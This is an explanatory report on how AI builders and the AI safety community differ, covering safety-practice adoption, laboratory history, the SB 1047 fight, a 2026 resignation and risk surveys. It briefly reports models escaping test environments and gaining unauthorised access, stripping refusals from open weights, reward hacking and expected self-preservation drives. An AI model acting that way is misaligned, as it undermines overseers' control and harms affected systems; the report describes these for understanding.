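# AI builders and the AI safety community: how they differ and which safety practices get adopted

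## Who are the AI builders and the AI safety community, and what counts as adoption?

AI builders are people whose main work is making or shipping AI models and products. They include a researcher training a new model at OpenAI and a two-person firm that puts a chatbot on a shop's website. The AI safety community is a smaller group of researchers, funders and advocates whose shared aim is to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Much of its work is on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend.

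AI builders and the AI safety community overlap, most visibly inside the companies that train the most capable models, but they often differ in background, concerns and reading. Builders have adopted some ideas from safety research as ordinary engineering practice but not others. It is not obvious how much the divide between the groups affected which ideas builders adopted. The answer depends partly on who counts as a builder and what counts as adopting a practice.

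### What different builders can change

An AI model is a large network of connections, each with a strength, called a weight. Training adjusts the weights until the model's output improves. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so few organisations do it, and most builders work with a model that someone else trained.

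Researchers at frontier laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose models and can influence more stages of a model's development and use than other builders can. They choose the training data, shape the model's behaviour in later rounds of training and help decide whether to release it. Their companies mostly keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet, so they can also watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw a faulty version. They see much less of what happens once others build on the model. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, argue that the original developer is unlikely to predict or mitigate the risks of every change that others make to its model. Developers also can't fully control a model's behaviour through training, because even the people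 who train these models understand their inner workings poorly.

Downstream developers build products on someone else's model. A company that builds a customer-service assistant on a laboratory's model can write its instructions, choose which documents and tools it can reach, and add guardrails, which are checks outside the model that filter its inputs or outputs or limit its actions. Sometimes the company can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on the company's own examples. It cannot redo the original training and often knows little about it. Williams and colleagues warn that downstream developers may therefore be unable to identify the risks of their own modifications. Their paper covers only developers who modify a model, but a definition that also includes those who use one unchanged is more useful for thinking about adoption, because they still decide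 what to test and when to ship.

Open-weight developers, such as the Chinese company Z.AI, train models and then publish the weights for anyone to download. Before release they have much the same choices as a frontier laboratory, but afterwards they lose most of their ways to reduce risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI wrote with the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reviews an existing set of risk-management protocols for steps that assume the developer can restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release. An open-weight developer can do none of these once the weights are published. A repaired version helps only if the people who downloaded the old one switch to it.

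Releasing a model's weights gives downstream developers control over it. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model, remove its refusals and run it unmonitored. Developers can also weaken a model's safety training by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets had this effect. A laboratory that hosts its own model can protect every customer by adding a filter once. With an open-weight model, each downstream developer has to add the filter separately, unless the original developer can build protection into the weights that survives further training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists reliable ways of making a model "unlearn" dangerous capabilities as something for researchers to develop.

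### The AI safety community

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field of AI safety to philosophical arguments by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky about machines that did not yet exist. Bostrom argued that a machine far more capable than people could turn out extremely well or catastrophically, and that the gap between those outcomes justifies working on alignment in advance. Yudkowsky is more pessimistic and holds that any superintelligence derived from current methods would escape control and cause human extinction. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, made reducing such risks a moral priority and has strongly influenced the field since.

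In the mid-2010s the concern acquired institutions. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) records an open letter for safe and beneficial AI with more than 8,000 signatures, and the founding of the Centre for Human-Compatible AI in August 2016. The same year brought *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda whose lead author, Dario Amodei, went on to co-found Anthropic. By Roytburg and Miller's account it turned the philosophers' worries into technical work, under five headings:

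- negative side effects, or damage that a system does on the way to its goal
- reward hacking, or scoring well by a route that the designer did not intend
- scalable oversight, or supervising a system when people cannot check everything it does
- safe exploration, or learning by trial and error without trying anything disastrous
- robustness to distributional shift, or coping with situations unlike those in training

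These problems all make sense without assuming a superintelligence. An engineer whose recommendation system was behaving in unintended ways could recognise several of them, which gave safety researchers and builders shared problems to discuss.

The community still kept a strong character of its own. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who studied the community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They described close-knit networks that shared a jargon and relied heavily on trust and reputation. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) relays critics' complaint that the community's ties to effective altruism and related movements shut out other voices. It adds that the field has since broadened to include technical work on governance and the safety of whole systems.

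AI ethics is a different research field from AI safety, though outsiders often confuse the two. Its researchers focus on fairness, accountability and transparency in systems already in use. If a lending model rejected applicants from one district, a safety researcher would tend to ask whether the developers gave the model the wrong objective, while an ethics researcher would tend to ask whose past treatment the data reflect and whether the applicants can appeal. A company that audits its model for bias has therefore probably learned from ethics research, and the safety community shouldn't be credited with the audit.

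It is harder to say how separate the fields are. Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Yet they also classed 51% of authors with two or more papers as "mixed". They sorted papers by keyword, and a single paper with terms from both lists makes its author mixed, so the 51% probably overstates how many people work in both fields. Their data also leave out preprints and forum posts, and the safety community conducts some of its debates on forums.

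Safety researchers and builders are even harder to separate. Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the safety community, observed in about 2022 that people worried about AI had started the leading AI companies. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. OpenAI's founders presented it as a safeguard against dangerous AI, and a group of its safety researchers left to found Anthropic. DeepMind and OpenAI had two of the largest safety teams of the time. The blog compared this to oil companies and environmental activists belonging to one "fossil fuel community" and going to the same parties. It also gave reasons for the arrangement: the companies paid for safety research and gave researchers access to their newest models, and open hostility might have turned other AI researchers against AI safety.

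For some people in these laboratories, then, building AI and researching its safety are the same job. But this history covers only three companies, and it gives no reason to expect the same overlap among downstream developers, who are far more numerous. People who work for the same company may also disagree about risk, so surveys have to measure their beliefs about it separately.

### Awareness, nominal adoption and effective adoption

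A safety practice is a repeatable engineering or organisational step meant to reduce harm from an AI system. A company might sell a customer-service assistant built on another firm's model. If its engineers have only read that careful teams run evaluations (repeatable tests of what a model or product does) before each release, the company is aware of the practice but has not adopted it.

Then the company buys an evaluation tool. Every night the tool checks whether the assistant invents refund policies or leaks customer data, and it files a report. Over two years, several versions fail and the company ships them unchanged. This is nominal adoption, because the practice exists on paper and in the company's software but doesn't affect what the company builds or releases. Adoption becomes effective when the results change what the company does, for instance when a bad score delays a launch or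 leads an engineer to rewrite the assistant's instructions.

It is a warning sign if a tool has never blocked a release, but it does not prove that adoption is nominal, because the team might have fixed every failure before launch. Adoption is more than nominal if the tool changed the product, but an outsider can rarely see whether it did.

Car seat belts went through the same stages, as *Diffusion of Innovations* describes (Rogers, 2003). A 1966 federal law put belts in every new American car, but people could choose whether to wear them. In 1974 the government required a device that stopped the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated it so much that Congress reversed the rule. A release process that halts on a failed evaluation works much like that device, and it may well provoke similar resentment.

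Documents are the easiest evidence of adoption to count among AI companies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, which set out how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which is critical of the safety community, argues that the community's way of assessing catastrophic harm shaped such frameworks. That is real influence, but a published framework alone establishes only nominal adoption, and establishing more requires evidence about particular releases.

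### How new practices spread

Rogers's theory of the diffusion of innovations describes how something new spreads through a social group over time. Rogers divides the individual decision into five steps: learning of the innovation, forming an attitude to it, deciding whether to adopt it, putting it to use, and confirming or reversing the decision. He defines adoption as a decision to make full use of the innovation, which is a stricter standard than buying it. The company with the unused evaluation tool has made its decision but stalled at the fourth step, putting the tool to use.

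Researchers can easily miss this kind of stall. In the third edition of the book, Rogers (1983) admitted that diffusion researchers had paid more attention to the decision to adopt than to what people did afterwards. Asking companies in a survey whether they "use evaluations" has the same weakness.

Five attributes explain much of why some innovations spread faster than others. All five concern how potential adopters perceive the innovation.

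- **Relative advantage** is how much better it seems than what they do now.
- **Compatibility** is how well it fits their values, experience and needs.
- **Complexity** is how hard it seems to understand and use, and it slows adoption where the other four speed it.
- **Trialability** is how easily they can try it on a small scale.
- **Observability** is how easily other people can see the results.

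People can fail to recognize a practice's advantage even when the evidence for it is good. In 1601 the English captain James Lancaster gave lemon juice to the sailors on one of four ships, and they stayed healthy. On the other three, 110 of 278 men had died of scurvy by the halfway point of the voyage. The British Navy did not adopt citrus until 1795.

Peers often influence adoption more than evidence does. The classic study tracked the adoption of hybrid seed corn among 259 Iowa farmers. Only 10% had adopted it after five years, but 40% had three years later, and all but two had by 1941. Farmers typically first heard of the seed from a salesman, but it was mostly neighbours who persuaded them. Rogers concludes that most people rely on the opinion of someone like themselves who has already tried the innovation. The same seems true of software developers. Witschey, Zielinska and colleagues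 found in *Quantifying Developers' Adoption of Security Tools* that seeing peers use such tools was the strongest predictor of using them. If this carries over to AI, another builder's example will influence builders more than a safety researcher's recommendation.

Many safety practices have the further handicap of being preventive innovations, which people adopt to keep something bad from happening. Rogers's examples include insurance, seat belts and vaccination. He argues that such innovations spread slowly because the benefit comes at some unknown future time, if at all, and is hard to observe, since success means that the bad event doesn't happen.

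This tendency has exceptions. Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen (2023), in *Recognizing the preventive quality in the adoption of innovations*, surveyed 284 people in Finland about renting solar panels or buying solar electricity. They expected the preventive benefit, limiting climate change, to discourage people, but found that it contributed most to the intention to sign up. The respondents had chosen to answer a survey on an electricity company's website, and they reported intentions, which are weaker evidence than actions. Still, the result suggests that prevention can attract people who already care about the harm.

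The five attributes favour the imaginary company buying the tool much more clearly than acting on its results. Buying it brings a quick advantage if a large customer has asked for proof of testing, and the customer can see the reports. Automated tests are familiar to software teams, and the company can try the tool on one product before paying for more. Holding back a release has a visible downside on a known date, while the harm it prevents might never have occurred. It also clashes with a culture of shipping on schedule, and someone has to decide how bad a score must be to stop a release, which is harder than running the test. Trialability is not the main obstacle, because the company could try the rule on a minor update first. The customer's pressure may even contribute to the problem. Rogers reviewed incentives in family planning and found that they produce more adopters, but that people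 who adopt partly for the reward have less reason to continue. Similarly, a company that bought the tool to win a contract may have less reason to act on the results once the customer signs.

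## How did the two groups grow apart?

AI builders and safety researchers began as separate groups and later worked side by side in a handful of companies, where competition turned their differences of opinion into quarrels over what to release and when. From about 2023 the quarrels spread into politics, giving people who had never met a safety researcher a reason to form an opinion about them.

### Separate origins, money and meeting places

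Alignment research began outside universities, unlike many of the techniques behind modern AI. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago, and his essays, and even his Harry Potter fan fiction, drew many of today's prominent researchers into the field, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe" until quite recently, says David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares academics' suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

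US federal agencies had little interest in funding alignment research, so most organisations in the field turned to donors who worried about advanced AI, often people with strong ties to effective altruism. The best known is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to the publication Transformer, it had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for very powerful AI. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which was criticising the field.

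Researchers who expected human-level AI within a few years saw little point in waiting for peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he likens to three years in any other field. Many researchers posted instead on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in rationality, or on the AI Alignment Forum, where even people who work on alignment professionally must earn the trust of existing members to get in. Krueger asked safety researchers outside academia why they avoided mainstream venues, and a common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

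The two groups' vocabularies also diverged. Roytburg and Miller point out that ethics researchers study "transparency" while safety researchers study "interpretability", though both want to understand opaque models. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer what happens inside a model. Researchers in natural language processing, the older field of getting computers to handle text, complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods. A builder trained in natural language processing could easily see a safety paper as familiar work under a new name.

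Some of this may be out of date. Readers who replied to Transformer said that most participants in MATS, a leading training programme for alignment researchers, now publish at a major conference, and that safety organisations recruit well beyond effective altruism. Builders also left the universities, for much the same reasons as safety researchers. Training a leading model became too expensive for a university, and machine learning researchers of every kind now post papers online before review. Since both groups left academia, many of them for the same companies, their distance from it can't explain why they disagree.

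### What the co-authorship data measure

Roytburg and Miller measured one of these divisions on a large scale, though only the one between AI safety and AI ethics. They searched 102,329 papers for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove false matches, leaving 6,442 papers. From these they drew a network of authors, with a line joining any two who had written a paper together. They dropped authors with only one paper, which left 4,564 people. Their main result is that 83.1% of the lines join two people in the same field.

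Some of that clustering could be accidental. To check, they shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors 1,000 times, and separately rewired the co-authorship links at random while keeping each author's number of links the same. Neither procedure produced as much separation as the real network has. In the real network, a chain of five or fewer co-authorships connects 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. The fields are therefore further apart than chance would predict, though not enormously.

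The 83.1% seems to measure how often people collaborate with others who lean towards the same field. This is a weaker finding than the one Roytburg and Miller describe, which is the share of collaborations between people who focus exclusively on one field. Their description can't be right, because about one collaboration in six crosses between the fields. Co-authors share a paper and therefore its label, so a purely safety author and a purely ethics author could never have written anything together. Roytburg and Miller seem to have assigned the many "mixed" authors to a side, since the separate rates they give, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, fit the overall figure if every author in the calculation belongs to one side or the other.

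They also conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few individuals, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two fields. The share was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of that concentration is probably typical of research networks in general.

Roytburg and Miller's study has no separate category for builders. They set aside nearly 96,000 papers that belonged to neither field, and many of the people who build models would have written papers in that group. A direct test would count how often safety researchers write papers with builders, but even that would miss most downstream developers, who seldom publish at research conferences. For builders, the study is only indirect evidence that people can attend the same conferences, work on overlapping problems and still mostly collaborate with their own side.

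### Safety and competition inside OpenAI

The founders of the leading companies worried about AI before they had products to sell. In a 2015 blog post quoted in Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He co-founded OpenAI later that year. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was debating strategy with Yudkowsky in 2013, before he worked in the technology industry. Scott Alexander's essay *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) uses that debate to trace how concerns about safety and winning came into conflict inside OpenAI.

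By 2017 Amodei belonged to a two-person safety team at OpenAI and feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety to be first. Page Hedley, the company's policy and ethics adviser, recalls suggesting to executives that laboratories could form a coalition and eventually coordinate with an international body something like NATO. He says Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. Alexander describes years of office politics between Amodei's safety faction and Brockman's business faction, in which Brockman usually prevailed. Alexander sympathises with the safety side, but also calls Amodei anxious to the point of paranoia about releasing the team's work.

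Brockman's question was reasonable. A company that can't raise money can't train a leading model, and then has little influence over how others train theirs. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 and ran into the same problem. Interconnects' *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*, an essay from autumn 2024 by a researcher who works on open models, recalls that Anthropic said repeatedly at its founding that it did not want to contribute to an arms race. By the time of the essay, many people thought it had the strongest publicly available model. The essay attributes this change to the need for capital, because a laboratory that needs something like $100 billion has to look normal to investors, whatever its founders believe. That seems a better explanation than a change in beliefs, since the leaders of these companies kept warning about AI.

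OpenAI had a formal safeguard against this pressure, a non-profit board that controlled the company. In November 2023 the board fired Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. There is little evidence that the firing was a coup by the safety community, and Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, said that the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. But many outsiders saw it as a coup, partly because two of the directors had ties to effective altruism. Whatever the board's reason, the firing damaged relations between the two groups, because safety advocates learned how little formal power the board could exercise against staff and investors, and builders saw it nearly destroy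 a successful company.

The next split was clearly about safety. In July 2023 OpenAI formed a "superalignment" team, led by Jan Leike and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of its computing power. Both leaders resigned in May 2024. Leike said that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about core priorities for quite some time and that his team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed. He also wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes this line alongside later resignations. Fortune (2024) named eight more safety researchers who had left by that August, including the co-founder John Schulman.

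Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic, another company that builds AI. The Interconnects essay argues for staying, because making ChatGPT somewhat safer does more good than making a perfectly safe system that nobody uses. But researchers who stayed had less freedom to tell outsiders what they found. Transformer reports that from about 2022, OpenAI and DeepMind restricted what staff could publish, and a former OpenAI employee remembers policy, communications and legal staff combing through papers for unflattering implications.

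### Acceleration and the fight over SB 1047

By the time of the board crisis, some builders had their own movement opposed to effective altruism, called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which began online in 2022. Its supporters hold that faster technological progress, especially in AI, is the surest way to make people better off, and that delay also harms people, such as patients who die without a treatment that AI could have found. The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which lists "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the ideas it describes as enemies.

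The point about delay is serious, and many safety researchers also expect great benefits from AI. They differ from accelerationists mainly over whether society could recover from the worst mistakes. Moving fast and fixing problems is sensible if it could, but a few years' delay looks like a small loss if it couldn't. It is hard to say how many builders ever held the accelerationist view, because a movement that exists mostly on social media tends to look bigger than it is.

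California's Senate Bill 1047 gave builders a more practical reason to care. Anyone developing a model that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write a safety plan, assess whether the model could cause catastrophic harm, and be able to shut it down. Developers could have been liable if they neglected these duties and severe harm followed. Interconnects describes the bill as an attempt to regulate based on the safety community's principles, including testing before release and treating the scale of training as the main thing to monitor.

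Supporters thought that start-ups had nothing to fear from the bill, because almost none spend $100 million on training a model. But many start-ups build on models whose weights a large developer has published. They argued that if that developer might have to answer for what a stranger did with a modified copy, it would stop publishing weights, and they would lose the models they build on. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, made this argument in Fortune in August 2024 and added that university researchers would suffer as well. Open-source developers also objected to the shutdown duty, because nobody can recall weights once other people have downloaded them. Legislators amended the bill so that the duty covered only copies under the developer's control, but the worry about liability remained.

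Engineers also objected that the bill regulated a technology when it should have regulated uses. The same model can draft a birthday poem or help run a hospital, and on this view only the second needs strict rules. The Interconnects essay takes the same view, as did Governor Gavin Newsom, at least in public. When he vetoed the bill in September 2024, he said that it did not consider whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment and that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The essay suggests that messier political reasons probably mattered more.

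Supporters could answer that some dangers belong to the model itself. If a model can help someone make a weapon, the company that trained it is best placed to find out before release, and a shop that uses it as a chatbot can do nothing about the danger. Much of the disagreement was about what each kind of builder controls. The bill's drafters had in mind a frontier laboratory that can test a model and withhold it. Open-weight developers and the start-ups that rely on them saw duties in the bill that they couldn't meet or that would cut off their supply of models.

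The Interconnects author thought most people didn't care about SB 1047 and that the noise came from a vocal few in the open-source and safety communities. The fight over the bill therefore shouldn't be taken to represent the views of all builders.

### Coxon's resignation and the backlash

The dispute reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. He said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would go faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making such a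 decision alone.

People inside the industry had said similar things before to far smaller audiences. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, according to Lichtenberg, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's in 2024. Timing probably explains part of the difference. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Lichtenberg adds that the public had already turned against data centres, and that people can find a claim more plausible just because they keep encountering it. True and false warnings can both spread this way, so the number of views is not evidence that Coxon was right.

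Evan Hubinger, a colleague of Coxon's who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon's account. Coxon and Hubinger apparently agree about the danger and the state of the work, but they disagree about whether someone who believes this should stay at Anthropic.

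Forlini (2026), a Fortune reporter who covers AI, complained that Coxon had frightened readers without telling them what to do. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a doom loop, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. A much angrier campaign against safety advocates in general began on X.

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, an analysis for the newsletter Model Republic, Johnston (2026) used keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts, picked out dozens of accounts and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. Some called effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tied AI safety to the "woke left". Others attacked METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. All nine had been around for some time but spiked after Coxon resigned. Johnston attributes much of the activity to accounts with links to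 the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and industry-backed political groups such as Leading the Future. He also found heavy posting by commentators with no known industry ties, and a few left-wing critics who consider safety fears industry hype.

Johnston is a party to the dispute because he works for the Midas Project, an advocacy group that campaigns for closer scrutiny of AI companies. He looked for accounts that were pushing these arguments and then looked into who ran them. This method can show that industry-linked accounts were prominent in the backlash, but not what share of all criticism came from them. A simultaneous burst of posts doesn't prove coordination either, because everyone was reacting to the same news.

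Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, reports that the super PAC Leading the Future has spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 midterm elections and campaigned against candidates who want stricter regulation of AI. Andreessen Horowitz backs it. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife promised it $50 million, but he has since reportedly withdrawn his support after a backlash.

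Critics of the safety community also have a fair point about money. Johnston concedes that the community's groups are well funded and deserve scepticism. Coefficient Giving funds non-profits, academics, training programmes and some of the journalism about them. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier laboratories, and it has hired from organisations in the same philanthropic circle. Transformer warns that funders and researchers who live and work so close together may mistake groupthink for truth.

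Leclerc writes in *Closing the Gap*, a personal newsletter, that two people's money pays for almost all AI safety work, whereas many smaller funders have supported AI ethics. In October 2025 ten foundations announced a further $500 million for work on AI and society, which Leclerc describes as about four times Open Philanthropy's annual spending on AI safety. But the foundations' money covers five years, so it comes to $100 million a year, somewhat less than the annual safety spending of about $125 million that the comparison implies.

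People in a field with so few donors may neglect questions the donors find uninteresting, and they have some incentive not to conclude that the danger has passed. This is a good reason to check their work, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real.

### Do the warnings serve hype or regulatory capture?

Sceptics also suspect the companies' motives. They say that a laboratory that calls its product dangerous is advertising how powerful it is, or drawing attention away from harms that AI already causes. The most common accusation is regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to keep competitors out. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* reports that in October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of fearmongering to win laws that would benefit itself and burden smaller start-ups with paperwork.

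Alexander replies that all of these stories are clearly false, and he gives three reasons. Experts with no company ties are just as worried, including many of the academics in a 2024 survey. Company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. And the corporate plots these stories describe would be incredibly dumb.

There is good evidence that the warnings are sincere. Amodei's record goes back to 2013, and former employees have made sacrifices to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI. Alexander does overstate the independence of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, by listing him among experts without ties to a major AI company just after saying that he worked at Google until 2023. But removing Hinton from the list would not change the evidence much.

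A company can believe its own warnings and still prefer rules that suit it, so sincerity doesn't settle the charge of regulatory capture. The laws the companies supported are more useful evidence. OpenAI, Google and Meta all objected to SB 1047, which would be odd if these incumbents wanted regulation to protect them. OpenAI's president pledged millions to a group that fights regulation. Anthropic was the only major laboratory to endorse SB 53, the later California law that Sacks had in mind, which sets reporting requirements for large AI companies and so burdens Anthropic before any start-up.

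This record is hard to reconcile with an industry-wide plot. It doesn't rule out the narrower suspicion that Anthropic is acting in its own interest, since a company gains when the law requires what it already does, and a reputation for caution may attract customers and staff. Whether a particular bill would entrench large companies depends on its text.

The hype theory fits OpenAI's internal habits badly. A former researcher there told Transformer that the bar for publishing claims about how good AI will be was much lower than the bar for discussing its downsides. If the company thought that danger sold products, it would have less reason to discourage papers about it. But Transformer makes a related charge, which Alexander's evidence does not address, that company leaders warn of catastrophe and then present themselves as the responsible people who must build the technology before someone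 worse does. They may well believe this, but they are still using the danger as a reason to build faster, and every laboratory can make the same argument at once.

### Splits inside the laboratories

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, so that builders could slow down. The signers included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By September, Anthropic had removed a pledge to halt development if it failed to control its models' risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). The two positions are compatible if people at Anthropic think stopping would help only if other companies stopped too, because otherwise someone else would take the lead. Amodei had worried about the same problem in 2017.

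Pachocki's view doesn't fit either camp. He says the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other people's AI, but that racing forward at all costs seems absurd once one understands the stakes (quoted in Willison, 2026).

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company that autumn over how it learns from mistakes. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026) reports that he objected to "iterative deployment", in which OpenAI releases a system and strengthens its safeguards when problems emerge. Most software engineers work this way because real users find faults that tests miss. Robinson thinks AI has become too dangerous for this approach and wants it handled as rigorously as a nuclear plant. He also complained, in The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who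 led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), that rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little time for care. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

Safety researchers also disagree with one another. *Big Picture AI Safety (2024)*, a set of 17 interviews with experts, found more opposition than its author expected to standard views, such as the belief that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. At the frontier laboratories, a job title is a poor guide to what someone thinks about risk, since some people who train the models want to slow down and some who study their safety think it right to keep working there. Most of the people on record resigned, signed something or posted in public, and nearly all of them worked at a few large companies. Downstream developers hardly appear in this history except as opponents of SB 1047.

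## How much do builders and safety researchers disagree about AI risk?

Safety researchers worry much more about an AI catastrophe than other AI researchers do, but most people in both groups think the danger deserves attention. Three surveys support this, though each has serious weaknesses. The surveys reached many people besides the few who resign in protest or argue about AI online. But almost all the respondents write research papers, so the surveys are poor evidence about engineers who build products on someone else's model.

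### How far apart the groups are

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) compared builders and safety researchers directly. Field sent a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The 111 who replied rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

The statements came from earlier interviews, in which Vael Gates put standard arguments about existential risk to about 100 AI researchers in 2022 and asked what they thought. Field used a language model to extract the objections from 42 of these interviews, then turned the nine most common into statements. Some of the statements concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defines as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

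| Statement (average rating out of 5) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
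| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Safety researchers and industry differ most, by two points, on whether people exaggerate the risks. Yet the industry group also leaned towards saying that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Someone can think the warnings go too far and still want people to work on the problem.

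People in industry were only slightly less likely than safety researchers to expect advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. But they were much more confident that someone could switch off a misbehaving system, and much less convinced that current methods lead to AGI. Their scepticism seems to be more about how soon such systems will arrive and whether people could control them than about whether uncontrolled systems would be dangerous.

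These averages probably come from only seven safety researchers and 14 people from industry. Field reports that safety researchers made up 9.3% of respondents and people from industry 16.3%. That would be about 10 and 18 of 111 people, but no whole number out of 111 comes to 9.3%. The percentages do fit a total of 86 answers, with 8 from safety researchers and 14 from industry. Each of the safety researchers' averages is a whole number divided by seven (1.57 is 11 ÷ 7, for example), which suggests that only seven of them were counted. Each industry average is a whole number divided by 14.

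A two-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even in groups this small. But most of the safety researchers had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey, so they may not be typical of their field, where researchers often disagree.

The smaller gaps mean very little. Industry respondents disagreed most strongly that safety work is a waste of time, but the groups would have tied if two of the seven safety researchers had each answered one point lower. The safer conclusion is that no group thought safety work was a waste of time, and only 17% of all respondents agreed that it was. Respondents give up nothing by rejecting that claim in a survey, but they do give something up when they delay a product.

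### Over half, or 3%?

Two larger surveys from 2024 seem to contradict each other. Alexander describes one in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would drive humanity extinct or leave it severely and permanently disempowered, and 72% thought safety research should have a higher priority.

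Grace has run this survey four times since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The previous round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents, and Field says roughly 40% of them put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. Concern may have grown between the two rounds, but the figures may come from differently worded questions.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) is based on 4,260 responses to a survey of AI researchers that a team at University College London ran in June and July 2024. The team asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered it. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, allowing up to three for each answer. Only 3.4%, or about 126 people, mentioned existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%),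 misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

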